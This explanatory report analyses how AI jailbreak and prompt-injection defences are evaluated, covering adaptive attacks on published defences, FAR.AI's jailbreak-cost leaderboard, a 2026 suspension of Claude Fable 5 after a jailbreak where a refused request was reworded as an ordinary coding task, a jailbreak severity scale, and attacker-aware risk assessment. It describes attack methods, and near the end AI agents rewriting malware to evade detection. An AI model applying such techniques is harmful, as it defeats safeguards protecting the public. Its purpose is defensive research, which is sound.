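Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of old attacks, or run a general search program with little computing power. To check how reliable such tests are, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and succeeded more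 than 90% of the time against most of them.

Two of the 12 defences, marking retrieved text as data and repeating the user's request after it, had helped GPT-4o agents finish more of their users' tasks in an earlier comparison. The standard attacks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces, succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search raised the success rate above 95% for both. An online contest with more than 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on marking and 178 on repetition.

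One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's request did not stop the attack, because the agent was still trying to fulfil that request. A fixed collection of attacks that only distract the agent would not reveal this weakness.

Another defence added an automatically optimised instruction to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. Its developers had used other automated attacks while building it, but new attacks succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues noticed no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the added instruction and without it. The instruction had stopped particular prompts without removing the underlying weakness.

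A test with fixed attacks shows whether a defence stops known attacks. Failing it is strong evidence that the defence is weak, as with the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. We learn little when a defence passes, because the developer can adjust it until it does, and a real attacker can then look for a new attack. Athalye and colleagues reached the same conclusion about image classifiers in 2018, but many researchers did not apply it when they turned to language models.

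High success rates for adaptive attacks are also easy to misread. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large amount of computation, and for some attacks access to the model's internals, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. They did not measure what resources an ordinary attacker would need. They also tested each defence separately, so the results don't show how a commercial system with several layers would perform. And they had to check the successes by hand, because a program that searches for a high score may fool the automated judge instead of the model.

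### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison that estimates how much money an attacker would need. Timm and colleagues divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. They tested these combinations on flagship models from four companies, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

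Each of the five domains had 72 requests. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Testing every combination on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only if at least four succeeded. They repeated this check on 24 further requests before running the full test.

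| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert set was half the size of the random one. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to any particular model, so someone attacking only one of these models might do even better.

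Newer models were not always safer. Red-teaming with expert combinations found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, it found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. It found none in any domain for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Timm and colleagues credit the two companies' results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and argue that competitors could adopt the same methods, which are publicly described.

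Each dollar figure is an average, the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. This overstates the result, because a jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology.

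The article also gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, but one estimate in the technical report is $206. The higher figure applies to an attacker who stops after finding one jailbreak, pays to confirm that it is reliable and gains little from near-duplicates. Both figures are defensible, but they measure different things, so a price is hard to interpret without its definition.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which a real attacker would first have to build. They also depend on what each company charges for its model. If two models had identical safeguards and one cost twice as much per query, it would appear twice as hard to break. The four models ranked in the same order whichever assumptions the researchers varied, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

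The automated judge may partly explain why no biological jailbreaks were found in Grok 4.5. It missed 20 of the 60 real biological jailbreaks in the validation sample. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on only about 67% of them, below the 75% threshold. The judge may miss fewer of the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces, and ten expert combinations did pass the threshold with Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's error rate makes the Grok 4.5 result less reassuring.

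Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. Some jailbreaks made models much less accurate in earlier studies, but Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research in which this loss disappeared as models became more capable. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are consistent with this, so developers can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers less accurate.

### What zero findings show

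Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations does not prove that none exists, but it limits how common they can be. If a share *q* of all combinations were universal, the chance of drawing 1,000 without finding one would be

(1 − *q*)<sup>1,000</sup>.

This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%. If universal jailbreaks were more common than that, the search would probably have found at least one. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. With *q* at 0.3%, someone searching at random would need about 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues combined a similar limit with the cost of testing to get a lower bound of $14,200 for each domain.

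The bound depends mainly on how much testing the researchers did. Testing twice as many random combinations without success would roughly double it, even with the same safeguards. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 bound in biology, where random search also failed against them. The figure therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

It also applies only to the combinations in FAR.AI's collection. Timm and colleagues excluded every method that repeatedly queries a model and changes the attack in response, because running such searches for so many combinations would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The excluded methods include UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which beat classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore passed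 a large test of fixed attacks, but the study did not test them against attacks that adapt to the model, which Nasr and colleagues consider the harder test.

The validation also could not show how often the judge would miss a real jailbreak from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The researchers checked 200 responses from these companies' earlier models, but none was a real jailbreak.

FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, and the results are best used that way. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable to attacks that two competitors' models withstood, but withstanding those attacks does not show that the competitors' models are secure.

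### Expert hours

UK AISI measures how long its specialists need to break a model. This captures some of what the leaderboard leaves out, because people can study each refusal and change their approach. In Davies's comparison of two models released six months apart, the older one took about ten minutes to break and the newer one took more than seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse.

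The increase is real progress, but it comes from only two models. Davies' team broke the older one so quickly because they used a public attack they already knew. If a developer blocks that attack, the time can rise from minutes to hours, even though the next attack may be no harder to find. Times also vary widely between developers, since the latest models from some took about 30 minutes to break and those from others took five hours.

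Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and special training. In a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold increase. This weak link is evidence against the hope that models will become safe simply by understanding requests better.

By the time of these reports, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. This is compatible with FAR.AI's zero findings, because UK AISI's specialists could adapt their attacks and may not have tested the same models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the UK AISI team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That time can't be used to extend the trend in biology, because companies protect against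 hacking and biology requests differently.

Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". A novice might need weeks for an attack a specialist finishes in an afternoon, or might never manage it. Specialists also improve. If they develop better tools each year and still need seven hours, the safeguards must have improved too, but the measurement would show no change.

A count of expert hours can also leave out preparation. UK AISI spent months developing Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and a later attack that reuses it could take much less time. A useful report of expert hours would therefore state who attacked the model, which tools they already had and whether the total includes the time spent building them. It would also describe what the jailbreak produced, since seven hours of work might yield a single vague answer or a method that anyone can reuse.

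## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in response to a reported jailbreak. Governments and companies had not yet agreed on what should happen when someone jailbreaks a model. The model was unavailable for almost three weeks, and the dispute led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

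### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

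Researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards in a more limited way. Willison (2026) quotes a description of their work by Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who had read their report. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws for security problems, and it refused. When they reworded the request as an ordinary programming task, it complied, and they turned its output into test scripts through a manual, multi-step process. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

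The government learned the news from Amazon's chief executive, according to Tech Policy Press. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

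Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure does not cover attacks adapted to evade the classifier.

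### What officials said

Anthropic said the directive contained no detailed explanation of the danger, and the government had not released the letter when ClearanceJobs (2026) covered the suspension on 17 June. Officials instead gave their reasons in interviews and on social media. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), one official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had earlier declined to pause the release.

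David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls after Amodei refused (The Executive Brief, *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*). Sacks hoped that Anthropic would repair the flaw and that Fable would go "back into general release" (Windows Report, *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*).

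The two accounts name different models. Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and restricted who could use it, so a jailbreak of Mythos 5 would be weak evidence about the safeguards on the product available to the public. Neither account explains what the technique would let an attacker do that other tools did not already allow.

Anthropic's account of the negotiations is also incomplete. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company said that Amodei and colleagues spoke with officials after learning that the controls were coming. They argued that the technique was simple, worked with other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In its public accounts of 12 and 30 June, Anthropic does not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model, and so neither confirms nor denies that Amodei refused one.

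The news site Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique. Evidence of that would have been a strong reason to act quickly, but The Executive Brief notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export law covered the case. The law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, but the letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled technology that a user had obtained from them.

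Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. As written, the directive barred foreign security engineers from using Fable 5 but not American criminals. It stopped misuse only because Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone.

### The case that the jailbreak was minor

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer a request that falls within the safety margin and is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified Amazon's technique as minor.

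Its main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. If this is right, attackers gained nothing from Fable 5 that they could not get from other models.

Moussouris broadly agreed. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research report. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy, but thought Fable 5 was worth more to defenders than the technique was to attackers. Willison agreed with her that the restriction was absurd, since dealing with security flaws is central to a coding model's work. Moussouris had worked at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, so her opinion carries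 weight. But Anthropic had asked her to review the report and given her the copy she read.

Weaker models' success on the same flaws shows that Amazon's results were unremarkable, but not what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the technique on harder code. Most of the flaws in the report were already known or planted for the test, and Anthropic called those in the demonstration it reviewed "relatively simple", so finding them does not distinguish a strong model from an average one.

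The government had some reason to worry about that, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but it published no direct test of this, which would have involved using the technique on difficult, unknown flaws and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5 and weaker models.

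Several important facts come only from Anthropic, including the results for the eight models and the 99% figure for the new classifier. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the directive, so this would be a striking endorsement, but it too comes only from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general judgement to CAISI.

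### When a jailbreak justifies a recall

Anthropic also argued that one narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

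Theory supports the claim that no developer can promise zero jailbreaks. In a June 2026 proof described by Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of NIST extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI safeguards and concludes that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. Like the earlier theorems about safeguards, the proof does not show how much work an attack takes, so regulators could still require developers to make attacks very hard.

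A threshold for recalling a model should consider what an attacker gains from a jailbreak as well as how broadly the jailbreak works. A universal jailbreak of a weak model might give an attacker nothing useful, while a narrow jailbreak of a strong model might reveal an unknown flaw in software that millions of computers run.

No one had publicly established a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the time it returned. A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed a broader success with methods that included disguised characters and fiction. Resilient Cyber calls the claim "alleged" and reports no test of how many kinds of request the methods worked on or how useful the answers were, neither of which could be established from screenshots of a few answers.

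In a July test described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But by 3 August, someone had found one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate security flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Jailbreaks had no equivalent, so the government and Anthropic had no common way to rate the severity of Amazon's finding. Anthropic outlined a severity scale for jailbreaks when it announced Fable 5's return. It then published an early draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a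 jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different targets or tasks |
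| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

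Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if the weakness will take a long time to repair or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

Amazon's technique shows how much a jailbreak's rating can depend on the first axis, capability gain. The technique was easy to use, and press coverage soon made it public, so it would score high on ease and discoverability. But if existing models could already do everything it unlocked, as Anthropic maintains, its capability gain would be zero and it would be rated CJS-0. Officials who thought it gave attackers even a small advantage could rate it much higher based on the same report.

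### The moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show that the capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. If a jailbreak had let a model find this flaw in December 2021, and no other tool could have found it, the attacker would have gained something valuable and the jailbreak would have received a severe rating. A jailbreak that lets a model find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0 because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing.

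This result is reasonable for Log4Shell because the scanners help defenders as well as attackers. But the baseline can also rise in ways that help defenders much less. If five companies release models that attackers can jailbreak to find unpatched flaws, the first jailbreak gives attackers a new ability and scores high. The fifth adds almost nothing to what they already have and may score zero, even though the flaws remain and attackers now have five ways to find them. Because the scale measures only what each jailbreak adds, a series of jailbreaks can score as harmless while the total danger grows.

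Someone also has to decide which tools belong in the baseline. The draft refers to widely available tools and models, a description that also fits open-weight models modified to remove refusals. Counting these models would permanently lower the scores of many jailbreaks, because nobody can recall open weights. Leaving them out would exaggerate what an attacker gains from a closed model.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (CVSS) deals with change by putting the lasting properties of a flaw, the changing threat and the circumstances of a particular user in three separate groups of measures. The CJS total mixes lasting properties with changing ones. A jailbreak's breadth may stay the same for months, but its discoverability can jump from the lowest score to the highest when someone posts it online. A CJS level therefore means little without the date and the list of tools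 used for comparison.

### Why add the scores?

Risk is usually a product, such as the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Adding scores can still make sense if each score is a logarithm. If the four underlying quantities are *x*₁ to *x*₄, then

log *x*₁ + log *x*₂ + log *x*₃ + log *x*₄ = log(*x*₁ *x*₂ *x*₃ *x*₄),

so adding the scores amounts to multiplying the quantities. Anthropic describes the five levels as "logarithmic in spirit", which fits this reading. But the sum would work this way only if a point meant the same multiple on every axis. It is hard to say why making a jailbreak one point easier to discover should matter exactly as much as one more point of capability.

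Suppose, for illustration, that every axis runs from 0 to 4. The table scores two imaginary jailbreaks.

| | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with one target, hard to use and secret | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Slight help with many tasks, easy to use and public | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

The total ranks the slight but popular jailbreak far above the expert-level one that could enable a serious attack. A reviewer could correct this by raising the expert-level jailbreak's rating, but the result would then depend more on the reviewer's judgement than on the sum. The zero-gain rule also means that if a reviewer decided the slight help was no help at all, a one-point disagreement would drop that jailbreak from 13 points to CJS-0.

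*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug-bounty programme 0DIN, rates jailbreaks with a weighted sum from 0 to 10. It gives 40% of the weight to how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, and the rest to how flexible it is across subjects and how dangerous its results are. A technique that breaks five companies' models instead of one gains two points from the number of companies alone. Anthropic's draft has no axis for how many companies or models are affected, although a jailbreak that works on every major model is harder for the industry to contain.

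### Who does the scoring

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, support the CJS scale but object to companies grading their own jailbreaks. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate successful attacks as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many companies keep their grading rules secret and that a finding one company considers serious may hardly interest another.

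Publishing the CJS rules makes biased scoring easier to detect. The ban on lowering a score has limited effect because a developer can influence the first score by choosing what counts as an existing tool. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic selected the models for comparison, ran the tests and judged the result. Its conclusion may be correct, but an outsider cannot check it without the prompts and outputs. Other parties have interests too, since a competitor may want a rival's jailbreak to look serious, and a government that has already restricted a model may not want to learn that the danger was minor.

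Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected developer. Software security has had a similar institution, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988.

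Resilient Cyber also prefers an independent owner for the scale and suggests OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project.

Access to reports matters as much as the scoring formula, because people can only rate jailbreaks they know about. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme through which anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5. The programme pays nothing, but researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, not to the seriousness of the risks.

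### Several small jailbreaks

A scale that rates jailbreaks one at a time can understate the risk from an attacker who has several. Suppose a harmful project needs three kinds of help, and a different narrow jailbreak provides each. Each jailbreak would score low on breadth, but together they would cover the whole project. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the level in such cases.

Reviewers can use that rule only if they know about all three jailbreaks. If each jailbreak affects a different company's model, each company may see one minor problem and give it a low priority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members actually share.

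The level also doesn't account for what the jailbroken model can do. Resilient Cyber notes that the same technique is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It warns that organisations using CVSS often ignored such differences and fixed flaws in order of their general score. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach for federal agencies with one that considers, among other things, whether attackers are already using a flaw. A CJS level could help a company decide which report to read first, but it would be a weak basis for an automatic recall.

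### Attempts at a standard since July

The US government has not published a threshold of its own for acting on a jailbreak. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier AI in August but decided not to release it. Developers therefore cannot tell from public documents whether a finding like Amazon's would lead to another suspension.

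Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could make companies' grading rules more consistent, but the companies under review would still control them.

On 10 November, the Frontier Model Forum's own proposal for a rating system modelled on CVSS became public. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it grades jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, so the main ideas of the July draft seem to have gained support beyond the Glasswing partners. However, the industry was still discussing proposals five months after the suspension.

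## Why a risk assessment must include attackers

Officials deciding whether to restrict a model and companies deciding whether to release one need an estimate of the harm it could do. The average harm from ordinary requests includes accidents but not attacks, so the risk from attackers must be calculated differently.

### Average harm and worst harm

Write *H*(*x*) for the harm that follows when a system receives the input *x*, and *D* for the distribution of inputs that ordinary users send. The risk of accidents, per request, is

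*R*<sub>accident</sub> = E<sub>*x* ~ *D*</sub> [ *H*(*x*) ],

where E means the average over *D*.

For attacks, let *a* stand for a whole plan, including the prompts, accounts and tools it needs. Write *c*(*a*) for what the plan costs in money, time and skill, including the work of discovering it, and *B* for the attacker's budget. Then

*R*<sub>attack</sub>(*B*) = max<sub>*a* : *c*(*a*) ≤ *B*</sub> *H*(*a*),

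which is the greatest harm from any plan the attacker can afford.

Suppose that one input in a million causes $1 million of damage and all others cause none. The average damage is $1 per request, which many companies would accept. But an attacker who finds the bad input can cause $1 million of damage every time they send it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, writing that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times. If the developer makes the bad input ten times rarer, the average drops to ten cents, but the worst case stays at $1 million unless the input also becomes too hard to find.

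*D* does not appear in the second formula, so even very good data about ordinary users reveal little about attacks. The result does depend heavily on the attacker's budget. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could probably make any deployed model fail, so the formula would give the same result for careful and careless developers. A useful assessment therefore states the budget, and preferably gives results for several, such as those of a lone amateur, a criminal group and an intelligence service.

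The two calculations can rank the same models differently, as in this invented example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests that get a harmful answer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cheapest way to get help with a weapon | Six weeks of specialist work | 15 minutes with a public jailbreak |

Model B is the better choice for a company worried about embarrassing mistakes in customer service, but a government worried about weapons should prefer Model A. Someone who saw only the first row would call Model B a hundred times safer.

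### Why attackers have no fixed probability

Some assessors try to fit attackers into an average by giving each kind of attack a probability. US methods for protecting infrastructure against terrorists did this with the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

One formula for risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attempted attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between these factors, and that intelligent opponents adapt their plans to what they learn.

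Suppose a company updates its filter every week, and each update has an even chance of leaving a gap. An attacker checks for a gap and attacks only in the weeks when there is one. An assessor who measures the factors separately finds an attack in half of all weeks and a gap in half, and multiplies them to get a successful attack in a quarter of all weeks. The true figure is half, because the two factors are correlated and every attack succeeds.

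Publishing an estimate can make it wrong. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too likely to fail. The attacks that the experts considered most likely then never happen. The same methods work better for natural disasters such as earthquakes, which are not affected by forecasts.

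Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect fully against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Under a conventional analysis, the defender should protect fully against B, since it looks like the attacker's better option.

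The table shows the expected deaths calculated from these numbers, assuming that an attacker chooses A if they find that both attacks would work.

| What the attacker can find out first | Everything spent on B | Protection split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The conventional advice is right only if the attacker learns nothing useful. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker could learn can choose the option with the least bad worst case, as Brown and Cox recommend, which here means splitting the protection.

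Jailbreakers are usually well-informed attackers, because they see each answer before deciding whether to continue. Assuming a fixed probability is a less serious error when the attacker plants a hidden instruction and never sees the result.

Cox instead proposes a two-level calculation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each set of safeguards, then chooses the set for which that response does the least damage. This is close to the min-max problem in adversarial training, except that the attacker pursues their own goal, which may not be to cause the most harm. For example, a thief who wants card numbers has no interest in shutting down a hospital. *R*<sub>attack</sub> is therefore an upper limit on the harm from one successful plan, and an assessor who knows attackers' motives can sometimes justify a lower figure.

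### Closing one of two routes

Suppose 100 people want a chatbot's help with the same crime, and each success does one unit of harm. Ninety use a role-play prompt and ten use a cipher. Both methods always work. The developer then blocks the role-play prompt completely.

An estimate with fixed probabilities falls from 100 units to 10, a reduction of 90%. But if the ninety switch to the cipher, harm stays at 100 and does not fall at all. More generally, if a share *s* of the ninety switch and succeed, the remaining harm is

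10 + 90*s*.

If half of them do, it is 55. The true benefit depends on *s*, which can't be determined from the original 90% figure. Closing the popular route may still be worthwhile, because some people won't know about the cipher or be able to use it. The developer can estimate *s* only by testing how hard the other route is.

Attackers can also switch between different companies' models. If ninety attackers use one company's model and the company makes it impossible to jailbreak, it can truthfully report that misuse of its model has ended. But the harm to everyone else stays the same if the ninety move to a competitor's equally capable model. An attacker who can use any model only has to cover the cost of breaking the cheapest one to break that is good enough for the job. FAR.AI's estimates of that cost for four leading models in July 2026 ran from about $58 to more than $14,000, so extra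 protection for the best-protected model would not affect anyone who could manage with the least protected.

If only one model is good enough for an attacker's task, its safeguards alone determine how hard it is to get an AI's help with that task. A developer should therefore estimate both the harm people could do with its model and how much of that harm would still happen if they had to use another one. The first estimate shows how much harm the developer could contribute to, and the second shows how much of it the developer's safeguards could prevent on their own.

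Real attackers do change their methods. In its September 2026 review of misuse, Anthropic describes criminals who broke into companies, stole the keys that the companies' programs used to access AI models, and moved their own work onto those keys. The victim paid for the queries, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the malware until they no longer did. A defender who expected any of these attackers to keep using last month's methods would have underestimated them.

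### Safety and security

Engineers in older industries usually use "safety" to mean preventing a system from harming the world around it, and "security" to mean protecting the system from people who want to exploit it. In aviation, safety covers maintenance standards and flying procedures, while security covers passenger screening and locked cockpit doors. Different specialists handle each, and a well-maintained aircraft can still be vulnerable to hijackers.

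Qi and colleagues argue that AI risk management needs both the safety and security perspectives and should name both. A failure of security often leads to a failure of safety, as when an attacker gets past a model's refusals and uses the answer to hurt someone. But people may mean different things by "safety". Researchers might campaign for safety rules assuming these cover attackers, while officials used to a narrower meaning write rules that leave attackers out. Translation adds to the confusion, because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security.

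Critics often point out that a jailbroken model's bomb-making instructions tend to be naive and useless, and the distinction between safety and security helps here too. The poor quality of the instructions is a good reason not to worry about that particular answer from a safety perspective, but from a security perspective the safeguard has still failed, and the same failure will matter more in more capable models. Qi and colleagues accept both judgements. They also defend refusal training against people who dismiss it because jailbreaks defeat it, arguing that it still reduces accidental harm.

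Qi and colleagues counted words in a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama 2 models as evidence that developers neglected security. "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never in reference to attacks on AI. Word counts are weak evidence, because a developer can discuss jailbreaks under the heading of safety. Developers have also published far more about attacks since then, including the classifier tests and red-teaming results from Anthropic and OpenAI. Later work has moved in the direction Qi and colleagues wanted. For example, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) calls for a single framework in which red-teamers look for both accidental failures and weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

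### The 2025 espionage campaign

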